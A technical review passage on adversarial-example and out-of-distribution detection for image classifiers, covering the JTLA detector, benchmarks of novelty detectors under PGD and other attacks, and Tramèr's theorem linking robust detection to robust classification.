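At each layer, JTLA finds the k clean images whose features are closest to those of the input, and counts how many belong to each class. Let kᵢ be the number from class i, and πᵢ the share of class i that is usual among the neighbours of clean images with the same label as the input. The test statistic is

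T = Σ kᵢ · ln(kᵢ / (k·πᵢ)).

It equals zero when the counts match the usual shares and grows as they diverge. The only setting is the number of neighbours. Raghuram and colleagues use n^0.4, rounded up, where n is the number of clean images, which gives 37 neighbours for 8,000 images.

Suppose k is 10 and there are three classes. A cat usually has 8 cats, 1.5 dogs and 0.5 birds among its neighbours, and a dog has 1.5 cats, 8 dogs and 0.5 birds. The network labels all three of these inputs "cat":

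| Input | Neighbours (cats, dogs, birds) | T compared with cats | T compared with dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 8, 2, 0 | 0.6 | 10.6 |
| Attacked dog | 3, 7, 0 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| House number | 4, 3, 3 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

The attacked dog is a poor match for cats and a good match for dogs. The house number matches neither.

The usual size of T varies from layer to layer, so JTLA converts each value into a p-value, the share of clean images of that class with a T at least as large. It then combines the layers by Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms:

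ln q = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L.

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values are independent, but those from a neural network's layers are not, because each layer works on the previous layer's output. This is less of a problem for JTLA because it sets its threshold from the scores of clean images rather than from a theoretical distribution. Raghuram and colleagues also tried a rule meant for dependent tests, and it did no better.

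This gives one combined value q for the predicted class and one for every other class. JTLA turns them into two different scores:

- for attacks, ln(largest q among the other classes / q for the predicted class)
- for unfamiliar images, −ln(q for the predicted class)

If the attacked dog has a q of 0.0003 as a cat and 0.006 as a dog, its attack score is ln 20, or 3.0. If a house number also has a q of 0.0003 as a cat, but no higher q for any other class, its attack score is at most 0, although its unfamiliarity score is 8.1, the same as the attacked dog's. A clean cat with a q of 0.1 as a cat and 0.0001 as a dog has an attack score of −6.9 and an unfamiliarity score of 2.3.

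JTLA therefore does not need bad examples, but it still has a separate score for each problem. An operator who expects both kinds of input could run both tests, but if each wrongly flags 5% of clean images, together they could flag up to 10%.

### How JTLA performed

The alternative is to use the unfamiliarity score for everything. Raghuram and colleagues compared the two scores on attacks. They measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a 20% false positive rate and rescaled it so that a perfect detector gets 100%.

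| Network and attack | Attack score | Unfamiliarity score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| SVHN, PGD at 1/255 | 80.3% | 77.4% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 92.1% | 89.7% |

The unfamiliarity score loses only one to three points, so a single score comes close to doing both jobs, at least against fixed attacks.

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, JTLA with the attack score almost always beat five other detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector, LID and the log-odds test. Using all the layers helped against PGD. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the logits alone did about as well as all the layers, which makes sense because that attack works on the logits.

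JTLA did better than the Mahalanobis detector on attacks but worse on unfamiliar images. Raghuram and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on house numbers and objects from CIFAR-100, and an MNIST network on images from the Not-MNIST dataset. JTLA beat two other detectors built from clean data alone. The Mahalanobis detector had an advantage because it needs examples of unfamiliar images, and it had trained on half of the unfamiliar classes before the test on the other half.

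Raghuram and colleagues also built an adaptive attack. Neighbour counts change in jumps, which gives an attacker no useful gradient, so they replaced the counts with a smooth measure of closeness to each class, summed over the layers. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + λ · [ln(closeness to the true class) − ln(closeness to the target class)].

JTLA remained among the best detectors on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the log-odds test had higher average precision than JTLA. On MNIST, the version of JTLA that uses Fisher's method got much worse as the perturbations grew, while a version that computes one p-value from all layers together beat every other detector. Raghuram and colleagues suggest this is because they aimed the attack at the Fisher version.

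That explanation makes the good results less reassuring, because nobody had designed an attack against the other version. The attack was also weaker than it could have been, because an image counted as a success once its predicted class changed, even if the detector would have rejected it, and the attack used the smallest λ that changed the class. An attacker who continued until the detection score was normal would have had a better chance of evading the detector.

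### Sixteen novelty detectors against ordinary attacks

Most novelty detectors are not presented as defenses against attacks, but they should still catch adversarial examples if these were simply unfamiliar inputs. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 such detectors in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. All 16 come from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for novelty detection, and work with an already trained classifier.

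Lorenz and colleagues attacked clean test images to fool the classifier. They didn't try to fool the detectors or alter any unfamiliar images, so this is the easiest of the three tests that Carlini and Wagner described. They used FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD that can change one small patch of the image by any amount. The FGSM and PGD budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

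These are the AUROCs of five of the detectors on an ImageNet network, a ResNet-50:

| Detector | PGD | PGD on a patch | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.1% | 22.2% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Energy | 0.1% | 10.6% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 48.4% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 51.0% | 73.3% | 65.1% |

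Against PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6%, and nine of those were below 1%. They included nearly all the scores based on logits or probabilities and several newer methods that trim or rescale the features before computing such a score. Only the two Mahalanobis scores worked well.

The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar but less extreme. Eleven detectors did worse than guessing against PGD, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 84.5%, the relative Mahalanobis distance 82.7% and the nearest-neighbour distance 69.2%. At a 5% false positive rate, the Mahalanobis distance caught 52% of the attacks and energy caught 0.4%.

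The ranking reversed on FGSM and DeepFool. On the ImageNet network, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was close to chance against both, while confidence and energy did moderately well. Lorenz and colleagues write that only the two Mahalanobis scores partly detected FGSM on this network, but in their own results energy had a higher AUROC than either. Only the relative Mahalanobis distance stayed above 50% on all four attacks, and only barely on the patch attack.

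This is probably because DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, where the network is unsure, while PGD continues until the network is extremely confident. A detector that flags low-confidence images will catch some DeepFool images and miss the PGD ones.

Lorenz and colleagues also proposed adding to the definition of an adversarial example a requirement that the attack change which parts of the image most affect the classifier's output. They measured this with Grad-CAM, which maps those parts. The maps often changed, but many stayed almost the same after DeepFool attacks, even though every one of those attacks succeeded. Such a change is therefore a poor requirement for the definition. It wouldn't work as a detector either, because measuring it requires the original image.

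### Features that are too weak or too strong

An AUROC of 0.1% means that the detector has found a very strong signal and is reading it backwards. The energy score shows how this happens. It is

E(x) = −ln(Σ e^(Zᵢ(x))),

where Zᵢ(x) is the logit for class i, and a higher value counts as more suspicious. The sum depends mostly on the largest logit, so the energy is roughly that logit with its sign reversed. An illustration with three classes:

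| Input | Logits | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House number | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | −2.4 |
| Dog, attack stopped at the boundary | 5, 4.9, 1 | 52% | −5.7 |
| Clean cat | 8, 3, 1 | 99% | −8.0 |
| Dog, attack continued well past the boundary | 20, 6, 1 | over 99.99% | −20.0 |

Unfamiliar images tend to activate a network weakly, so their logits are small and their energy is high. A strong attack does the opposite, producing features that look more typical of the wrong class than those of a real image from that class. An energy threshold that catches the house number therefore misses the second attacked dog, and lowering it enough to catch the dog would also flag the clean cat.

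One fix is to flag both unusually low and unusually high logits. That would have caught almost all the PGD images in the ImageNet test, but only because the attacker wasn't trying to avoid it. The logits pass through the normal range as they rise from 5 to 20, so an attacker who knows about the upper limit can stop within that range. Tramèr and colleagues beat the noise and step-count test in much the same way.

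Distances can work better here because features that are much too strong are far from the class average. But Müller and Hein found that distances can miss features that are too weak.

Together, the earlier and new results show how three detectors perform on both unfamiliar and adversarial images. All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images are from CIFAR-10, in the experiment by Ren, Fort and colleagues, and the PGD attacks are from Lorenz and colleagues.

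| Detector | AUROC on unfamiliar images | AUROC on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 80.1% | 27.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.9% | 84.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 81.0% | 77.1% |

The two groups used different networks, which could explain small differences between the columns but not the large gap for softmax confidence. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a reasonable compromise, but an AUROC of around 80% is low for a deployed detector, and these attacks were not adaptive.

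Lorenz and colleagues conclude that detectors do well on attacks or on natural shifts but rarely on both. Their own experiments contain only attacks, so they rely on published benchmarks for the claim about natural shifts. They recommend testing every new novelty detector against at least a strong fixed attack, and they regard resistance to adaptive attacks as a further step that need not be the goal of novelty detection. That is reasonable for a system with no opponents, but testing only against fixed attacks isn't enough for a system that has them. The Mahalanobis distance did well against fixed PGD attacks in their experiments but caught almost no adaptive attacks in the tests by Vashagh and Razavi-Far.

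### Training one classifier for both problems

A system can also handle both kinds of input without giving them the same score. In their survey, Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for any single method that protects a classifier from both. The usual aim is to label attacked images correctly and reject unfamiliar ones. For a classifier f, a novelty detector g and a perturbation budget ε, this means that

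- f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ of size at most ε
- g(x) accepts x if it comes from the training distribution and rejects it otherwise

This avoids the conflict over weak and strong features, because g does not have to detect attacks. The survey classifies the Mahalanobis detector as a looser case because it uses separate weights.

Many of the methods in the survey change how the classifier trains:

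- **PixMix** blends the training images with fractals and other complex patterns. On CIFAR-100, it reduced errors under PGD by 3.9% and raised the AUROC on unfamiliar images by 11.6%, compared with ordinary cropping and flipping.
- **Rotation prediction** adds a second task to adversarial training, in which the network has to say whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It reduced errors under PGD by 5.6% compared with adversarial training alone. The network's skill at this task also helps to recognise unfamiliar images, and raised the AUROC by 4.8% over softmax confidence.
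- **Adversarial pre-training** trains the network against attacks on a larger dataset first. It improved robustness to attacks by about 10% over the previous best model, and pre-trained networks were also much better at recognising unfamiliar images than networks trained from scratch.

One training method can therefore improve both abilities, which is some evidence that the two problems are related. But the improvements are modest, and they don't show that attacked and unfamiliar images share a signal a detector could use. Some methods of this kind have also been tested on only one of the two problems. RegMixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, improved novelty detection and accuracy on corrupted images, but its evaluation didn't include adversarial perturbations.

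The definition leaves out a third kind of input, an unfamiliar image that an attacker has altered so that the detector accepts it. A system can satisfy both conditions above and still label an altered house number "truck". The survey treats this as a separate problem, called robust OOD detection, and results are weaker there. One group used an image generator to search for unfamiliar images that detectors would accept. ATOM, a detector trained on adversarial examples, had an AUROC of only 69.4% against these images.

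### The same distance applied to language models

The Mahalanobis distance can also be computed for inputs other than images. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, from July 2026, applies it to text as well, to detect machine-written passages, watermarks and hallucinations (false statements produced by a language model). A pre-trained network converts each passage into a list of features, and the detector measures the distance from those features to a set of reference examples, such as human-written text or true statements.

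This method differs from Lee and colleagues' mainly in how it estimates the mean and covariance. A few stray examples in the reference data can distort both, so one version keeps only a fixed number of examples, chosen so that their covariance matrix has the smallest possible determinant, which makes them the most tightly grouped. The other version discards individual feature values instead of whole examples. Each class also has its own covariance matrix, though the matrices share part of their structure.

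| Task | AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector | Best AUROC of other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising text from GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Recognising text from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Finding false statements, without reference texts | 75.1% | not tested |
| Finding false statements, with reference texts | 55.7% | 64.4% |

The paper presents 75.1% as the best result on hallucinations. But the other methods need reference texts, so they were tested on a different dataset, where they did better than the Mahalanobis detector. A version that discarded whole examples reached only 60.8%. On watermarks, the detector was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A test given the watermarking rule was right about 71% of the time.

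The framework is "unified" only in the way the 2018 detector was, with one formula fitted separately for each task. All the adversarial examples in the paper are images made with fixed attacks. On CIFAR-100, the new detector did worse than Lee and colleagues' original against the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks, probably because so many covariance matrices are hard to estimate reliably.

No one tried to evade the detector in the text experiments. This matters less for hallucinations, which don't normally come from an attempt to evade detection. But people who pass off machine-written text as their own have a reason to evade it, and they can reword a passage until the detector no longer flags it.

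## The proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that is robust within a perturbation budget ε can use it to build a classifier that is robust within ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. The theorem covers all detectors, including those that nobody has attacked yet, so every claim of robust detection is also a claim about robust classification, where progress has been slow.

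### Three definitions of risk

In Tramèr's theorem, a "detector" is a classifier that may output ⊥ ("reject") instead of a class. A classifier with a separate detector also counts if the combined system outputs ⊥ whenever the detector flags the input.

Let x be a random clean input with correct label y, let x̂ be an altered version of it, and let d be the distance that measures perturbations. Tramèr defines three kinds of risk for a system f:

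- **Risk** is the share of clean inputs that f fails to label correctly: R(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y]. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure.
- **Robust risk** applies to classifiers that can't reject. It is the share of clean inputs for which at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong label: R_adv(f, ε) = P[f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε].
- **Robust risk with detection** is the share of clean inputs that f fails to label correctly, or for which some allowed perturbation gets a wrong label without being rejected: R_det(f, ε) = P[f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε].

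Subtracting each of the last two from 1 gives robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection, respectively. The table shows how four clean images would be scored if a rejection counts as a failure for a classifier.

| Clean image | Altered copies within ε | Robust classification | Robust detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | All labelled correctly | Success | Success |
| Correct label | Some labelled correctly, the rest rejected | Failure | Success |
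| Correct label | One accepted with a wrong label | Failure | Failure |
| Rejected | All rejected | Failure | Failure |

A detector therefore has to accept clean inputs and label them correctly, which rules out the trivial detector that rejects everything. It does not have to flag harmless perturbations. If an attacker alters a photograph of a dog and the detector still labels it "dog", the output counts as correct.

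### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Suppose a detector f has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The theorem states that one can build a classifier g with risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input z, which may or may not be altered, g works as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f accepts z, give the same label.
2. If f rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and copy its label.
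3. If there is no such input, guess.

The proof starts with a clean input x on which f succeeds at robust detection at distance ε. An attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away.

If f accepts z, its label must be correct, because z is within ε of x and f never accepts a wrong label there.

If f rejects z, the search can't come back empty. The clean input x is itself within ε/2 of z, and f accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input z′ instead, but the triangle inequality limits how far z′ can be from x:

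d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So z′ is also in the region where every label that f accepts is correct, and g copies a correct label.

The classifier therefore succeeds on every clean input where the detector does, so its robust risk is at most β. Without an attack, g repeats every correct answer that f gives, so its risk is at most α. It may be lower, because g also answers on clean inputs that f wrongly rejects. Computing g does not require knowing x, only that f accepts some nearby input.

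### An example on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, with one clean input at 0 (class A) and another at 10 (class B). A detector accepts inputs from −1 to 1 as A and from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects everything else. The budget ε is 4.

Starting from 0, an attacker can reach any number from −4 to 4. The detector accepts only those from −1 to 1 and labels them A. Starting from 10, the attacker can reach any number from 6 to 14. The detector accepts only those from 9 to 11 and labels them B. The detector's robust risk with detection is zero.

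The theorem gives a classifier that withstands changes of up to 2. Suppose the attacker moves 0 to 2. The detector rejects 2, so the classifier searches from 0 to 4. The accepted inputs in that range lie between 0 and 1 and all have the label A, so it outputs A. If the attacker moves 10 to 8, the classifier searches from 6 to 10, finds accepted inputs between 9 and 10, and outputs B.

The same detector is also robust to larger attacks, with any budget below 9, because it fails only when an attacker can move 0 as far as 9 or 10 as far as 1. The matching classifier is robust only for budgets below 4.5. With ε = 10, an attacker could move 0 to 5, and the classifier would search from 0 to 10 and find accepted inputs of both classes. The detector tolerates larger changes because it only needs the altered input to stay out of the other class's accepted region, while the classifier needs it to stay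 closer to its own class's region.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

The same factor of two appears in codes that protect messages against noise. A simple code sends each bit five times, so the only valid messages are 00000 and 11111. If noise flips one to four bits, the receiver gets a mixture of zeros and ones, so the code can detect up to four errors. To correct errors, the receiver picks the valid message that differs in the fewest places. This works for up to two flipped bits, but three flips turn 00000 into something closer to 11111.

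Tramèr's proof resembles minimum distance decoding in coding theory, which corrects a noisy message by finding the nearest valid one. Clean inputs correspond to valid messages, perturbations to noise, and the search for an accepted input to decoding. The receiver of a coded message has a list of valid messages, but the classifier g can only find accepted inputs by running the detector on candidates. A code's guarantee covers every valid message, whereas the theorem allows the detector to fail on a share β of clean inputs, and the classifier then fails on no more than that share.

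### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier g with robust risk β at distance ε/2 yields a detector h whose risk is at most β, as is its robust risk with detection at distance ε. The detector h runs g on the input z and on every input within ε/2 of z. If g gives any of them a different label from z, h rejects z. Otherwise, h outputs g's label for z.

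Take a clean input x on which g is robust at distance ε/2. Then g gives the correct label y to every input within ε/2 of x, so h accepts x. Suppose an attacker could find a z within ε of x that h accepts with a wrong label. Then g would have to give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of z. But the midpoint m = (x + z)/2 is within ε/2 of both x and z, so g would have to give it both labels, which is impossible.

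On the line, an ordinary classifier might label inputs below 5 as A and inputs from 5 upwards as B. With ε = 8, the detector built from it rejects every input from 1 up to 9, nearly the same middle region that the earlier detector rejected.

The converse relies on a midpoint between two inputs, which always exists under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and the other ℓp distances because halving a change halves its length. Tramèr states the result for arbitrary metrics, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the distance between any two different inputs is 1, which is a valid metric. With ε = 1, only the input itself lies within ε/2, so any classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs has zero robust risk at that distance. But an attacker who can make changes of size ε can replace a clean image of one class with a clean image of another. An accurate detector has to accept the new image, so it can't be robust.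 The first theorem still holds because its proof doesn't use a midpoint.

Digital images have a mild form of this problem because pixel values change in whole steps. A budget of 8/255 splits into two changes of four steps, but 3/255 has no exact half, so the classifier would need to withstand two steps instead of one and a half. Later theorems state the condition explicitly. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) restrict theirs to distances that come from a norm, such as ℓp distances. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) assume that each allowed perturbation can be split into smaller steps from a fixed set.

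The first construction preserves clean accuracy, while the second can lower it because h also rejects clean inputs close to a class boundary. The detector's clean accuracy equals the original classifier's robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. If the robust accuracy figure is exact, the resulting detector would be robust at 16/255 on 75.28% of images, but would accept and correctly label only 75.28% of clean ones.

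### Practical versions of the converse

Checking every input near z is usually impossible, but a defender can approximate the check. Some classifiers come with a certificate, a proof that the label stays the same within a given distance of an input. A detector that rejects every input without a certificate keeps the guarantee, but it rejects more clean inputs than necessary because a certificate may be missing even where the label is constant.

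Chen and colleagues instead use PGD to search for a nearby image with a different label, and reject the input if they find one. This gives no guarantee, since PGD can miss such an image. With an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, they measured 56.7% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 under a set of adaptive attacks. The same classifier reached 50.0% when it rejected low-confidence inputs. To limit rejections to about 5% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly, they searched only within about 1.4/255, far less than the 4/255 in Tramèr's construction.

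Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, consider Tramèr's construction too expensive to deploy and replace the search with a formula. They use the margin q, which is the gap between the largest output and the next largest. If a change of length r in the input can change the list of outputs by at most L × r, then an ℓ2 attack that changes the label from x to z must satisfy

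q(z) ≤ √2 · L · ‖z − x‖ − q(x).

For L = 1, a budget of 0.5 and a clean margin of 0.4, the attacked image has a margin of at most 0.31. A successful small attack therefore always ends near a class boundary, where a detector can look for it.

The defender doesn't know x and, for most networks, has no useful value of L, so the detectors estimate both from points near the input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they rejected every successful attack in the tests, but the proof covered only 62% to 82% of those attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the underlying network reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. This fits Tramèr's result, since such a detector is useful only if most clean images already lie well away from the classifier's boundaries.

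### The price of rejecting small changes

Robust risk with detection doesn't penalise a system for rejecting an altered image, however slight the change. Chen and colleagues object that such rejections can cause problems. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, even though the classifier could have read the sign.

Under this definition, a detector can score well even if tiny perturbations make it reject nearly every image. An existing method called CCAT is an example. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, it rejected just 1.82% of clean images and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection. But for 99.30% of test images, some perturbation of at most 0.02, or about 5 steps out of 255, made it reject the image. An attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could almost always succeed.

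Their alternative counts rejection as an error for changes up to αε, where α is a number between 0 and 1, and allows it for larger changes. For two classes, they prove that a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε′ can be turned into a system with a risk of at most β under this stricter rule, where

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

and the system rejects inputs within δε of a class boundary. Setting α = 0 and δ = 1/2 gives ε′ = ε/2, which is Tramèr's converse. The best choice for any α is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If the system may not reject changes smaller than half the budget, the classifier has to withstand 3ε/4 instead of ε/2. If it may not reject any allowed change, the advantage of rejection disappears. Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, so no cleverer construction can improve on it for every classifier and data distribution.

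Palumbo and colleagues use the converse in a setting where the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs, possibly after an attack, before making predictions. Seeing these inputs gives a guarantee at budget ε if some classifier in the chosen family withstands changes of 2ε. Adding rejection lowers this requirement to 2ε/3, although their algorithm may fail to find a suitable classifier.

Palumbo and colleagues also built a practical version, which had 73.9% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They compared this with the 79% that the best classifier they considered achieved at 4/255, because a higher result would have been suspicious. They treat passing this check as evidence that their evaluation is reliable, but it is weak evidence, because a poor attack can also produce a result below 79%. Tramèr's theorem also assumes a fixed detector, whereas they retrain theirs on the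 test inputs.

### Which results about classifiers also apply to detectors

The first theorem uses an existing detector and changes only how the system answers, so it requires no extra training data. Any limit that holds for all classifiers, including slow ones, therefore also applies to detectors.

One such limit is the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For certain tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier with a clean risk of at most α has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε. It follows that every detector with a risk of at most α has a robust risk with detection of at least β at distance 2ε. Otherwise, one could turn the detector into a classifier that violates the original limit. Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem implies 2ε. By the same reasoning, a proof that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification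 also applies to detection at twice the distance. Tramèr says that a known trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation also applies to detection.

Limits that depend on computing time do not carry over to detection, because the classifier g may have to search too many images. For an ℓ∞ detection budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, g has to search within 4/255. Each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but this is not guaranteed. It would fail if the detector had no useful gradient, just as a badly designed attack would.

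Researchers have used cryptography to construct tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one. An efficient robust detector for such a task would imply only a slow robust classifier, which is consistent with that result. Robust detection could therefore take much less computing time than robust classification, even though the two need similar amounts of data.

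### Detectors and attacks that the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about decisions on single inputs, so it says nothing about batch tests, which assign no labels that a classifier could copy.

The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that change only a small patch of an image, because its proof relies on the triangle inequality, which patch size can violate. Suppose size means the width of the smallest square that contains every changed pixel. Altering a 5-pixel-wide square in the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and then another in the bottom right corner takes two changes of size 5. The triangle inequality would limit their combined size to 10, but the smallest square that contains both is 32 pixels wide. A detector that is robust to any single patch of width 10 therefore might not be robust to two separate patches of width 5, so the proof fails.

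The definitions don't cover inputs far from all the clean data. In the line example, it makes no difference whether the detector accepts or rejects an input of 100. Likewise, an image detector can have a perfect score for robust detection while accepting every house number from SVHN, if none of them is within ε of a clean image. The theorem therefore doesn't show that detecting ordinary unfamiliar inputs is hard.

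The theorem can apply to a novelty detector meant to reject altered images, but only if labels are available. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), a study of attackers who copy a model by querying it, points out that a rule for deciding whether an input belongs to the training distribution doesn't supply a label. With only such a rule, the search in Tramèr's construction could find an accepted image but would have no label to copy. In the systems described so far, a classifier works alongside the novelty detector and provides the label, so the theorem covers the two together.

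In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain that the reduction doesn't apply to their theory of attack and defence because their attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly altered one, and both sides have limited computing power. They also judge a defender by how often it flags attacks compared with ordinary inputs, rather than by whether it catches each attack.

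### Whether unlimited computing power would help

The theorem casts doubt on a claim of robust detection only if the slow classifier it implies would be surprising. Tramèr argues that it would be, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that in a synthetic task whose classes follow bell-shaped distributions, greater robustness requires more training data, however much computing power the learner uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining difficulty is to be equally robust on new ones. The constructed classifier also gets its extra computing power only when it classifies an input, so it can't use that power to train a better network.

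Evidence on training mostly supports this argument. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), longer training on a fixed set of images brought diminishing gains, while a million extra generated images improved certified robustness. A model trained on 940 million images had filtered the generated ones, so they also carried outside information. Computing power still matters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to predict the robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers from model size and the amount and quality of data, and calculated the best result for a given amount of computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) summarizes such work on images as showing that scale alone is not a full solution.

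Doing extra computation on each input when the model answers is closer to what the theorem requires, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation, led by Francesco Croce, of image defences that work this way. None did better than ordinary fixed defences under adaptive attack, and all were slower.

More computing has made language models more robust in some conditions. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that letting models reason for longer made them more robust to many kinds of attack. But *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning steps. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which tested models that process images and text, extra computing helped most when adversarial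 training had already made the model fairly robust. This suggests that extra computing adds to the robustness learned from data more than it replaces it.

Gluch and colleagues also proved, under several cryptographic assumptions, that extra computing after seeing the input can help. They constructed a task on which a defence that does this is more robust than any fixed model can be. However, they designed the task to separate these two kinds of defence, and it involves generating an answer rather than choosing a label, so the result is little evidence about whether such computing helps classify photographs.

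Tramèr presents the claim about computing power as a judgment based on current evidence, not as part of the theorem. A detector that really was robust at a large budget would disprove the claim, because the search could then use computing power to achieve robust classification. The theorem therefore can't show that a detector's reported results are wrong, but it does show which classification result to compare them with and how large a breakthrough they would imply.

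## What fourteen published detectors were implicitly claiming

Tramèr illustrates the comparison with two invented CIFAR-10 defences: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a classifier that may reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. In 2022 researchers would have immediately doubted the first, because the best comparable classifier reached about 79% at 4/255. By the theorem, the second defence can be converted into the first, though the resulting classifier may take much longer to run. The second claim is therefore at least as strong, even though it sounds easier to believe.

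Tramèr then made the same comparison for 14 published detectors. Twelve of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best ones available, and none of the papers claimed such an advance. Tramèr likens this to one of computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a doubtful mathematical breakthrough: the method seems to yield something much stronger, which its authors never discuss.

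### From error rates to robust accuracy

Few papers on detection report robust accuracy with detection. Many do report a false positive rate, a true positive rate and the classifier's accuracy on clean images, and Tramèr converts these. A clean image can count as a failure in three ways: the classifier mislabels it, the detector flags it, or an altered copy fools the classifier and gets past the detector. The share of images that fail in at least one way can't exceed the sum of the three shares, so

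robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false positive rate − false negative rate − clean error.

The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses, or 100% minus the true positive rate.

One example is JTLA, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues that compares an input's neighbours layer by layer. Its CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. At one threshold, JTLA flags at most 20% of clean images and misses at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 size of up to 4. By the theorem, someone could turn JTLA into a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy (100 − 5 − 19 − 20) at an ℓ2 distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

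The subtraction double-counts images that are both mislabelled and flagged. If all the mislabelled images were also flagged, the clean failures would be 20% instead of 25%, and the result would be 61%. The formula therefore tends to understate what a paper claims, so the actual mismatch with classification tends to be larger than the calculated one.

The choice of attack is a bigger source of error, in the opposite direction. Robust accuracy with detection depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, while a published false negative rate depends on whichever attack the researchers ran. If a better attack exists, the true robust accuracy is lower than the formula gives.

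### The fourteen detectors

Four of the detectors have not appeared earlier in this report. Miller and colleagues (2019) look for features that would be unusual for clean images of the predicted class. NIC, by Ma and Liu (2019), learns patterns that hold within and between a network's layers on clean images. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues (2018), checks whether the prediction changes when an image is simplified, for example by reducing the number of colour levels. Jha and colleagues (2019) use attributions, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction.

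NIC and JTLA appear twice in the table because their developers tested them on two datasets. The last column shows the robust accuracy of the comparison classifier at half the detector's budget.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Robust accuracy with detection, at least | Classifier at half the budget, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
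| JTLA | MNIST | ℓ2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
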